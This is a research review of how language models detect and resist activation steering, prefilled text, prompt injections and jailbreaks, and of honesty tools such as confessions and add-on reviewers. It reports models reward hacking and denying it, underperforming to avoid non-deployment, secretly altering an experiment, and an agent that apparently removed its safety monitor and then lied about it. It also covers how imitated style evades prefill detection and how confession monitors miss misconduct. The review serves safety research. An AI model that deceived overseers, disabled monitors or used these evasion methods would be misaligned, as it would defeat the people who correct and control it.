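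The compliance rates may also overstate the harm. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used text patterns to classify responses as compliance or refusal, but a response that contains no refusal isn't necessarily dangerous. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared compliance and harmfulness rates in models retrained on Alpaca and found that compliance rates were generally higher.

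Neither resistance test measured whether the models detected the steering they failed to resist. The vectors that steered towards wrong answers were made with the same method as the training vectors, so the models could probably have detected many of them. The compliance vector came from a different kind of contrast, and the models may not have detected it at all.

### The missing control

Fonseca Rivera and Africa give two reasons why detection didn't help. One is that the detection signal leads to a report without correcting the answer. They found that injected vectors, whatever the concept, gradually turn towards one shared direction as they pass through Gemma's later layers. When they computed where a vector would end up and added that result directly at the last layer, the probability that the model reported an injection was 0.503, almost the same as with real steering (0.502). This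 signal is therefore enough to produce a report, but they didn't test whether it also affects the model's answers to other questions.

Their other reason is that retraining itself damages refusal. To separate this effect from that of detection, they would have needed a third version of each model that had the same training but did not learn to detect anything. The best control would keep the same prompts, injected vectors and written answers, but pair the answers with the injections at random. The control model would get as much practice at answering odd questions about injected thoughts, but its answers would carry no information about the injections. If it also complied with 23% of harmful requests, detection would not have caused the loss of refusal.

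The nearest substitute is an experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), in which Guo, Chen and colleagues retrained models on harmless examples alone. One setup used the Alpaca dataset and an adapter with the same rank and scaling as Fonseca Rivera and Africa's. After 5,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 44.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

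The Llama result shows that ordinary retraining can do more damage than Fonseca Rivera and Africa observed. The Qwen result is a closer match for Qwen2.5-32B, and it suggests the Alpaca examples may account for only a few of the 22 points. But the Qwen models differ in size, and the studies used different harmful requests and scoring methods. Even if the detection examples did most of the damage, the cause may have been training on thousands of short, formulaic answers rather than learning to detect steering.

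Guo and colleagues' results also suggest a way to improve the experiment that takes little extra training. In a model that had lost its refusals after retraining on harmless examples, the internal refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it. Replacing the final layer's activations with those from before the retraining restored 97% of the model's preference for refusing. Fifty safety examples were enough to restore refusals after retraining on 5,000 harmless ones. Researchers could restore refusals in the same way in a model trained to detect steering, check that it still detects steering, and only then test whether it resists.

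Even a clear negative result would apply only to detectors created by fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can install a mechanism for one task without revealing a general capacity. A detector that developed during ordinary training might be better connected to the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues first looked for resistance, then asked what role noticing played in it. They gave five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered the models towards an unrelated subject on every token of the answer. For each steering vector, they chose a strength at which the model's first attempt scored an average of about 30 out of 100 for relevance, compared with around 90 without steering.

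In one trial, McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while asking it how to calculate a probability. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. Another language model, acting as judge, gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics. The researchers call this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance, meaning resistance that comes from the model itself.

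Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials. It recovered successfully, meaning its last attempt was better than its first, in 3.8% of all trials, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. None of 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", so these figures leave out any silent recoveries. The researchers also tried to measure silent recoveries, but stopped when a human rated the apparent recoveries far lower than the judge did.

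The model recovered much more often when prompted to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Restarts rose to 31.7% of trials and successful recoveries to 14.8%. Roughly half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so recoveries rose because the model restarted more often.

Other prompts told the model that someone was steering it and named the subject. These also helped, but less than the instruction to watch for drift. This is the closest either study comes to testing whether knowing about steering helps, because the prompts supplied information the model would otherwise have had to detect. But the comparison isn't fair. These prompts told the model to ignore the steering, while the instruction to watch for drift told it to stop, and the judge gave credit only for stopping.

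McKenzie and colleagues also searched for an internal cause. They found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right questions and answers shuffled onto the wrong ones. Disabling all 26 reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling random features with similar activity left the rate at 4.2%, a change within the margin of error, so the reduction seems specific to the 26.

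These features can't be the whole mechanism, because nearly three quarters of the recoveries still happened without them. They don't simply detect off-topic text either, since about half of them were at least as active when the text was on topic. The researchers repeated the test on 20 new questions and report reductions of 30 to 45%. But for the full set of 26, by their figures, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a reduction of about 24%, which in their sample means 9 recoveries instead of 12.

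### Noticing the text or noticing the steering

A steered model might restart because it detects the change to its activations, or because it rereads its answer and finds that it doesn't address the question. To tell these apart, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled the unsteered model with the beginnings of off-topic answers it had produced under steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of these trials, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. On the same questions with steering and no prefill, it restarted in 2 to 3% of trials, and about half of the restarts improved the answer.

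Off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, even when there is no change to its activations to detect. The restart rate is lower under steering partly because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and chose questions in a way that left out answers the model had corrected early. That selection less easily explains why restarts also succeed less often under steering, so steering seems to interfere with the correction itself.

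A second control used 447 successful recoveries to examine how well the model stayed on topic after the restart, while steering continued. Steered answers with no help scored an average of 8.7 for relevance. When the researchers started the answer with on-topic text written without steering, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The text the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5.

A run of relevant text thus explains 21.8 points of the 45.8-point improvement, a little under half. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may arise because (1) the wording of the correction is especially helpful context, (2) the correction sets off other internal mechanisms, or (3) the model uses the steering itself as a clue to what it should suppress. Only the third would clearly involve the model monitoring its own activations.

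Selection could also explain some of the difference. All 447 cases were successes by definition, although only about half of restarts succeed. The continuations of the researchers' text included both good and bad ones. A fairer test would have the model write a new continuation after each correction and count the failures too.

### Practising corrections

McKenzie and colleagues then tried to train Llama-3.1-8B to recover. They had a Claude model write answers that each contained an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. The training covered only the text from the admission onwards, so that Llama wouldn't learn to go off topic. These examples made up between 10% and 90% of the training set, and the rest was normal answers.

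The more of these examples the model saw, the more often it announced a mistake and restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The experiment used one small model, and its training did not include steering. Zhang and colleagues did make models safer by training them to abandon harmful answers, but no steering vector was pushing those models back towards the harmful answer as they wrote the replacement.

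Both groups of researchers propose training models to answer correctly while the steering is active. This would target resistance directly, but success wouldn't show that noticing the steering was responsible, because a model could learn to cancel a vector's effect without being able to report the vector.

### Harmful requests may need a different kind of check

McKenzie and colleagues' result may not carry over to refusals, because they didn't steer models towards harmful content. In their experiment, a model recovers by returning to the user's question. If the question asks for something dangerous and the steering favours compliance, a harmful answer is on topic, and a model that checks its text for relevance will find nothing wrong. To recover, it would have to notice that it was complying with a request it normally refuses.

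Their choice of vectors widens the gap. They excluded the more abstract half of the features because, they say, models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Their example of an abstract feature is one for politely rejecting a user's request, so they probably excluded many of the features closest to refusal.

Steering with no obvious connection to safety can still affect refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors reliably changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, more so in larger models, and traced the effect to interference with refusal. If such a vector weakens a model's refusals and also pulls its answer off topic, the model might return to the topic but still not refuse, which would make its answer to a harmful question more useful.

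A better experiment, which neither study ran, would start with a model that detects steering and still refuses reliably. Researchers would steer it towards compliance, record in every trial whether it reports steering and how it answers, and then block the detection signal to see whether refusals fall.

### Resistance without noticing

A model can also withstand steering without monitoring anything. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's layers passively pull altered activations back towards the regions where activations from ordinary text lie, which they call basins. As evidence, they show that when they insert artificial activations into a model, the later layers gradually come to treat them more like natural ones.

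One study of Llama 3 8B found separate basins for refusal and compliance, which are regions that the model's layers pull nearby activations back into. Pushing the activations into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. On this account, the layers undo a weak push, but if a push crosses the boundary between basins, the same correction holds the activations in the wrong one. How well the model resists would then depend on the distance to the boundary, and the model wouldn't need to notice the push.

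The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test whose results are consistent with this. The author tried to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into calling a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer, while the larger ones became incoherent before they did. The author suspects this is mostly because larger models store facts more redundantly, which makes a fact harder to override with one vector. The test used a basic steering method and only a few questions, and readers pointed out that better methods might still work.

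### When the steering is a safeguard

Developers also use steering for safety, and a model that resists it could make it ineffective. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Steering suppressed that recognition, and the model then behaved as it would with ordinary users, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. A model that could detect the steering might treat it as evidence of a test. If it could resist the steering, the test would no longer show how it behaves in normal use.

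Anthropic announced that it would use steering as a safeguard in a released model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the two models' system card. In a narrow set of cases, the company planned to steer the model without telling the user, to keep it from helping to develop frontier AI models. After strong criticism, it changed the policy within 48 hours and now visibly switches those users to an older model. Under the original plan, a model that recovered from steering and returned to the user's question would have undone the safeguard.

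McKenzie and colleagues argue that the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from an attack. If recovery depends on relevance to the question, the model would tend to resist safety steering that pulls it off a dangerous question and miss an attack that makes it answer one. The protection would also be limited, since most people who can add vectors to a model's activations can also change its weights. Resistance would matter more if a company let customers steer a model without giving them the weights.

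## Noticing words inserted into the model's own turns

Anyone who can write in a model's turn can prefill its answer, without the access to activations that steering requires. Open models always allow this, and some commercial services do too. Some models can detect, mostly when asked, that someone else wrote part of their answer, but this has little to do with whether they follow the inserted words. They seem to resist mainly when they disagree with the content, whoever wrote it.

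### Comparing an answer with an earlier intention

In the "bread" experiment, a Claude model disowned a word prefilled in its response, but was more likely to accept it once Lindsey had added the vector for that word to its earlier activations. It sometimes invented a reason for having thought of the word. Lindsey left the text unchanged, so rereading the conversation can't by itself explain why the model's answer changed, even though a model could spot an unlikely word that way, as an outside reader could.

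The vector had to match the prefilled word and be added before the reply. Adding it only while the model processed the later question about whether it had meant to say the word did not have the same effect. In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the vector worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers, whereas the best point in the concept injection experiment was two thirds of the way through. The two abilities therefore seem to use different mechanisms.

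G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain its appeal, sometimes prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", and then asked the model whether its answer had been prefilled. When they replaced the model's stored information about the request with that from a different request, "Describe haggis", the prefill matched what the model had apparently set out to say, and the model mostly stopped reporting it. Across five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill fell from 56–99% to below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth. The same swap could also make the model report a prefill when it had chosen the food itself.

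The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. Llama also becomes less certain of its next words after foreign text, even when it isn't asked about the text, but G. and Lindsey found that this reaction uses a different mechanism. A model that can detect a prefill might therefore still continue from it, because it doesn't check in time.

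G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to prefills could be used to defend against jailbreaks. Before a model answers a harmful request, its activations should normally indicate that it is about to refuse, and a compliant prefill would contradict that. But if the prompt also contains a jailbreak that suppresses the intention to refuse, there may be no contradiction to detect.

### Separating detection from refusal

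When a model breaks off bomb-making instructions that were prefilled into its turn, it may have noticed that someone else wrote them, or it may just object to their content. Wang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They prepared 1,527 questions, worded each seven ways, and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

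They then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer, in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence
- in the first 25 or so words of its answer, also cut off
- in a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

To measure resistance, they had another model judge whether the final choice differed from the inserted one. To measure detection, they asked the tested model afterwards whether it had written all of its earlier text, and made it answer without reasoning.

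Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the inserted openings and 9% of the inserted earlier answers. It never flagged its own unaltered text. These rates depended heavily on the prompt. Opus detected less when the researchers asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning prefill attacks, and it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning under the strongest prompting they tried.

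Wang and colleagues also tried warning Opus about prefills at the start of the conversation. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. The warning included an instruction to refuse to be steered by text Opus hadn't written, so Opus may have resisted more because of that instruction rather than because it was more aware of the prefills. In conversations where the earlier answer was genuine, the warning raised the rate at which Opus abandoned it from 1% to 12%.

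### Detection without resistance, and resistance without detection

The correlation of 0.08 between detection and resistance, from the first section, covers eight models. Four of them detected almost nothing, so it is weak evidence on whether detection helps a model that can detect insertions. The results for Opus 4.5 are more informative. The table shows how often each combination of detection and resistance occurred when the inserted text opposed the model's preference. The first and last rows are approximate because they come from subtracting the published figures from the totals. The first three examples come from published transcripts, and the last is an illustration.

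| Result | Example | Reasoning | Opening | Earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and resisted | After reasoning that favoured knitting a scarf, Opus chose origami and denied writing all of the text. | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| Resisted only | After an opening that praised city weekends, Opus chose the countryside but claimed the whole answer as its own. | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Detected only | The answer chose chewy gummies. Opus later denied writing it all, because it has no sense of taste. | 11% | 28% | 4% |
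| Neither | After an opening that praised blockbusters, Opus chooses blockbusters and claims the answer. | 40% | 53% | 63% |

Opus resisted about 20% of the inserted openings it detected and 18% of those it didn't, so detection made almost no difference. With inserted reasoning, it resisted about 69% of the cases it detected and 38% of the others. Detecting an insertion and resisting it are therefore sometimes related within a single model.

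That still doesn't show that detection caused the resistance, because the researchers asked about detection only after Opus had answered. Resistance can create evidence of tampering. In one case, the reasoning leaned towards a saltwater aquarium, but Opus chose freshwater in its answer. Opus then cited the contradiction as a sign that someone had altered the text, but the contradiction existed only because Opus had resisted.

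### Style and preference

Detection depends largely on style, at least in Claude models. When Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Haiku 4.5. Rewording did not affect detection by Gemini 3 Flash, the only other model that detected inserted text better than chance. It also had no consistent effect on resistance.

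Better imitation makes inserted text harder for Opus to detect. When the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus's own answers to imitate, Opus's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for openings and earlier answers. Resistance also fell, but by less. An attacker who can imitate a model's style could therefore evade most of this detection.

Resistance depends mainly on what the inserted text argues. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text argued for the option the model didn't prefer than when it argued for the one it did. This is partly true by definition, since a model that agrees with the inserted text has nothing to resist. A separate test gives better evidence, because Opus resisted more often the more consistently it had preferred one option before the experiment, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

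The difference was even clearer when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with weightier questions about ethics and about an AI's own conduct, such as whether it would seek power. With inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 49% to 87%. Its balanced accuracy at detection, the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text, fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Opus reversed itself, it said that it had been overthinking or that the question was loaded, but almost never that someone else had written the text.

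These questions are the closest in the study to harmful requests, though they are not requests for help with anything dangerous. The answers to them suggest that a model's objection to the content can protect the model even when it doesn't recognise the tampering. The same objection could make a model look more aware of prefills than it is, which is why the study also needed the harmless questions.

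### Agents and longer conversations

Developers also use prefills to test AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which the tested model appeared to have sabotaged research, accessed data without permission or committed other serious misconduct. After the model added its next message, the researchers asked whether it had written the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases.

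This result has no false positive rate because the researchers had no comparable transcripts of misconduct by Opus itself. A model that denied all misconduct would have scored 100%, so the high rate may reflect what Opus is willing to admit to.

With harmless transcripts, the researchers could test whether models told their own work from that of other models, and the results were inconsistent. Opus 4.5 did well on software tasks but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every software transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

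GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to claim software work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed, regardless of who had done it. Gemini claimed a repair made by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

A fault in the testing software created another misleading clue by attaching tags to GPT-5.2's messages that the tested models could see but people reading the transcripts could not. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing them changed its results on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. Anyone who reuses transcripts this way should check exactly what the model receives.

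To compare models, Wang and colleagues gave 14 of them the same conversations and replaced one reply in each. Opus 4.6 did best. It would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversations, each model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases.

In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement text was an unrelated passage about the software tool LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the likelihood that someone had inserted it at 100 out of 100 when asked, but when asked only to continue, it ignored the passage and returned to the earlier subject. This fits the finding in Llama that the check runs only when the model has to report, so a developer who wants warnings of tampering would have to ask for them.

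### Training models to recover from flawed reasoning

A more direct way to protect a model is to insert bad reasoning during training and reward the model for recovering from it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began by showing that models needed this protection. They gave several reasoning models the first 200 words of reasoning from a much less safe model. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 72% to 35%.

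The RECAP training method inserts flawed reasoning into half of the safety examples. Harmful requests come with reasoning that leads towards compliance, and harmless requests that sound dangerous come with reasoning that leads towards refusal. The model continues from there, and the reward depends on its final answer. The model is trained only on the text it adds, so it never learns to produce the flawed reasoning. Because that reasoning errs in both directions, the model can't earn high rewards by always refusing.

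The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning. The first four rows show the percentage of safe answers, and the last shows the percentage of harmless requests the model helped with.

| Test | Llama-8B, ordinary | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT, flawed reasoning inserted | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
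| WildJailbreak | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress jailbreaks | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

RECAP clearly improved refusal under attack without making the models refuse more harmless requests. It also helped Llama resist kinds of attack that were not in the training. Safe answers rose from 52–63% to 79–85% for requests disguised as programming tasks, and from 71% to 88% for requests with GCG's machine-generated suffixes. Between 12 and 21% of these attacks still succeeded.

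The flaws themselves mattered. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no insertion, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing the inserted reasoning. Inserting flawed reasoning into every harmful example also worked less well than inserting it into half, because the model then never practiced starting safely by itself.

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-reflection, because the trained models more often revised their reasoning partway through. But the models must also have learned to disregard unsafe reasoning when writing the answer. In one test, the researchers replaced all of the reasoning with unsafe text, so the model could write only the final answer. The RECAP models answered safely 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for the ordinary versions.

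RECAP's training did not reward the model for recognising that someone else had written the reasoning, and the researchers did not test whether it could. The model might have learned to distrust unfamiliar writing, but it also improved on ordinary jailbreaks, where all of the reasoning was its own, which suggests it learned more than that. RECAP is therefore good evidence that developers can train resistance directly, but it doesn't show that detecting prefills contributes to that resistance.

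Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that a fixed set of flawed openings covers too few of the mistakes a model will make. Their method collects the model's own unsafe reasoning during training. A separate guard model marks where the reasoning first becomes unsafe, and the trained model later restarts from that point and earns a reward for a safe answer. They report better resistance to jailbreaks, especially unfamiliar ones. Because the model wrote the unsafe words itself, it can't detect them by looking for signs of another author and has to recognise the problem in the content.

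### Instructions hidden in webpages and documents

An attacker who can't write in the model's turn may still be able to insert text into something the model reads. In a prompt injection, a webpage, document or tool result contains instructions meant to divert an AI agent from the user's task. The agent should treat these instructions as information, not as a request. Obeying them isn't always a failure to refuse, because they may look harmless.

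Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured separately whether models notice prompt injections and whether they follow them. They collected 38,675 webpages containing injections, most of them found on real websites, and made a clean copy of each. In one test, a model judged whether a page contained an injection. In another, it carried out a user's task on the page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection in the first test.

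That figure alone doesn't show that noticing is useless, since many of the models flag nearly every attack. It is more informative to compare two models with similar detection rates. The published accuracy figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 99% of the attacked pages in their HTML form and GPT-5.5 about 98%. Yet Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. The difference must lie in what the models do during the task. A model may not check for injections unless asked, or it may recognise one and follow it anyway.

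An agent that stopped whenever it flagged a page would often stop needlessly. Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 21 to 28% of clean pages, depending on the format, and GPT-5.5 flagged 19 to 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4 to 5%, but its accuracy implies that it missed about a fifth of the attacks in HTML pages. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the paired pages made fewer errors overall than any of these models and wrongly flagged 1 to 7% of clean pages. For this task, a separate filter seems to work better than asking the agent to monitor what it reads.

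Experiments on activations also suggest that information about an injection can be present well before it affects what the model does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied five open models given the role of customer service agents. In Qwen3-4B, the main model, a simple classifier could detect an attack from the activations at every layer, including the first. In cases where a model had obeyed the attack, they replaced its activations at one layer with the average from cases where it had resisted. This had little effect in the early layers, but at the most effective late layer it reversed 77 to 92% of the decisions to obey.

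The early signal may only be a response to suspicious wording. When the attack used disguised spelling, classifiers that read early layers lost more accuracy than those that read late layers. Most of the attacks also came directly from the user. When Wen and colleagues placed the instructions in retrieved documents, replacing the activations reversed 43% of the decisions, but a random vector of the same size reversed just as many. The experiment therefore doesn't establish where a model decides to obey an instruction hidden in a document.

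## Reporting and judging one's own conduct afterwards

Models rarely report problems unprompted, so a developer may have to ask, most simply after the model has finished. OpenAI trained a model to answer such questions honestly, and in tests designed to provoke misconduct it usually disclosed what it had done. Ordinary models judge themselves less reliably, and rate their work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one.

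### Rewarding only honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model produces a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer complied with each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

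During training, the answer earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the answer's reward. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and also earns one for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds.

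OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. The judge needs no advance information about whether the model broke a rule, so developers can add confessions to any training task, not just specially built traps. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing a chain of thought.

### Why honesty should be the easier course

A model that learns to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because the two rewards favour different strategies. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating earns more. Now suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time. The model still does better by confessing, as long as

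$$P(\text{judge accepts an honest admission}) > P(\text{judge accepts a false denial})$$

This should often be true. A model that cheated on purpose can point to the line of code where it cheated, and the judge can check an admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for hidden faults.

The argument is weaker when the fault is a matter of opinion. A judge can easily confirm that a program cheats on a test, but it may not agree that a story revealed too much about burglar alarms. If the judge considers the story harmless, a model that confesses to harm could receive a lower reward than one that denies it.

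OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak grader for both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the model admitted more of them in its confessions, eventually nearly 100%.

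The result fits the argument, but OpenAI did not repeat the test without confession training. A model that learns a trick might also become better at recognising it, so the honesty reward may not be the only cause. Word counts are also unusually easy to check once someone has pointed out the problem.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misconduct as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Little changed when it had behaved well. Training may therefore have made the confessions more thorough and decisive without correcting any lies.

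Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, where the model had a reason to underperform because it was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit.

### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI's headline result is a false negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over its tests. This is the share of all trials in which the model misbehaved and then did not confess. The total includes trials in which the model behaved well, so the rate is not the share of misconduct that the model failed to confess.

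Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 1,000 trials. A rate of 4.4% means that it fails to confess in 44 of them and confesses in the other 156, or 78%. In general, if it misbehaves in a share $b$ of trials, the share of misconduct it confesses is

$$1 - \frac{0.044}{b}$$

The headline figure of 4.4% is the share of all trials in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. A model with this figure would have confessed to 91% of its misconduct if it misbehaved in half of the trials, to 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, and to none if it misbehaved in only 4.4%. The figure is a useful estimate of how much misconduct goes unreported in these tests, but it doesn't measure honesty on its own.

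### Misconduct the model does not recognise

Almost all of the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model had not noticed, which suggests that deliberate deceit was rare. But the model may also fail to confess after some jailbreaks, because they work by making a harmful answer seem acceptable.

In a confession, a model first lists the standards its answer should have met, and a jailbroken model may list the wrong ones. After writing the story about the burglar and the alarm, it might list staying in character and including realistic detail, and correctly report that it did both. The confession would be sincere, but readers would not learn from it that the model had been jailbroken.

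How well confessions work may depend on the jailbreak. DAN left Llama's internal harm signal high, so the model might admit the harm when asked. Under CodeAttack, the signal partly returned during the answer, and the model might use it in a later report. A model that has convinced itself that the user is a security professional could repeat that argument in its confession. OpenAI's two posts report no test on jailbroken answers to harmful requests, so these are only predictions. Retraining might also make confessions less reliable, since the altered Qwen models in *Behind Harmful Compliance* mostly denied being unusually compliant.

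A confession's fixed format also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer developers' questions honestly but leave out problems they did not think to ask about, which a chain of thought might expose. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. The tests were not an ideal comparison because most of them concerned the influence of hints and biases rather than wrongdoing.

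Even an accurate confession comes too late to prevent the bad behaviour it reveals, as OpenAI acknowledges. Asking a model about its conduct can still be worthwhile. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment and disclosed it only after direct questions. But in October 2026, an OpenAI agent that had removed a safety monitor from a program falsely told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

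A developer could hold back each answer until the model has produced its confession, then block any answer it admits was harmful. Penalizing the model in training for misconduct it confesses is riskier. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that this could make confessions less effective, because the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding what it did.

### A reviewer that is switched off during the answer

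*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate add-on to the model's weights to produce the honest report. The add-on is off while the model answers, so training it cannot change how the model normally behaves. After the answer, software switches the add-on on, and it writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its grading system and to deny doing so. One flaw was that the grader supposedly gave higher scores to answers that mentioned countries' populations, even when this information was irrelevant. The table shows how well different reviewers recognised answers that exploited such flaws.

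| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without the add-on | 0% | 0% |
| An unaltered Llama reading the answers | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The altered model, with the best add-on | 96.6% | 4.7% |

The add-on was better than the unaltered Llama at telling which answers to flag, not just more willing to flag them. Its sensitivity ($d'$) was about 3.5, compared with 2.0 for the unaltered model. The add-on was trained as a reviewer and the unaltered model was not, which may explain some of the gap. But the add-on's reviews often named the invented flaws, which an outside reader could not have known about. This is good evidence that it drew on information stored in the altered model.

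It is less clear that the add-on needed the activations from the original answer. In the version above, the add-on is also active while the model rereads the conversation, which slightly changes those activations. When Dietz and colleagues left them unchanged, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. This result gives little support to Barak and colleagues' hope that a confessing model benefits from access to the internal states behind its answer.

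Dietz and colleagues also tested whether the reviewer would catch jailbroken answers. They attacked Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B by hand and with an automated tool. An attack succeeded if the model wrote something harmful and the reviewer passed it. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the reviewer never passed a harmful answer. When the tool targeted the reviewer, it succeeded after about four attempts on average.

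Thirty attempts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, or higher if some attempts did not get the main model to write anything harmful. The training data also included jailbreaks and malicious requests, so the reviewer had already seen similar cases. Still, an attack that gets past a model's refusals evidently does not always mislead its later judgement. A short addition to its instructions made Qwen's reviewer withstand 50 further attempts, but none of the changes the researchers tried helped Gemma's.

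The reviewer was good at detecting most kinds of misconduct that were missing from its training, but it detected invented statistics very poorly unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. This resembles OpenAI's finding that confessions mostly omit mistakes the model didn't notice.

### Confessing under pressure

A model may confess in ordinary conditions but not when it has a reason to hide something. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained a model to admit factual errors and then tested whether questioning could identify its hidden aims. It did so with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Without this training, the model lied under the same conditions and scored 0.

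A serious side effect of this training is that the model also learns to give wrong answers, because the examples show it giving a wrong answer half the time and then admitting it. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tried to avoid this in GPT-4.1 by using mistakes the model had made on its own instead of supplying them.

They tested the two versions under pressure by placing right and wrong answers in the model's turn and telling it to argue for them and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was truthful, and subtracted the rate at which it confessed after right answers from the rate after wrong ones.

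| Training examples | Difference in confession rates under pressure | Errors on facts the model had known |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied mistakes | 48 points | 48% |
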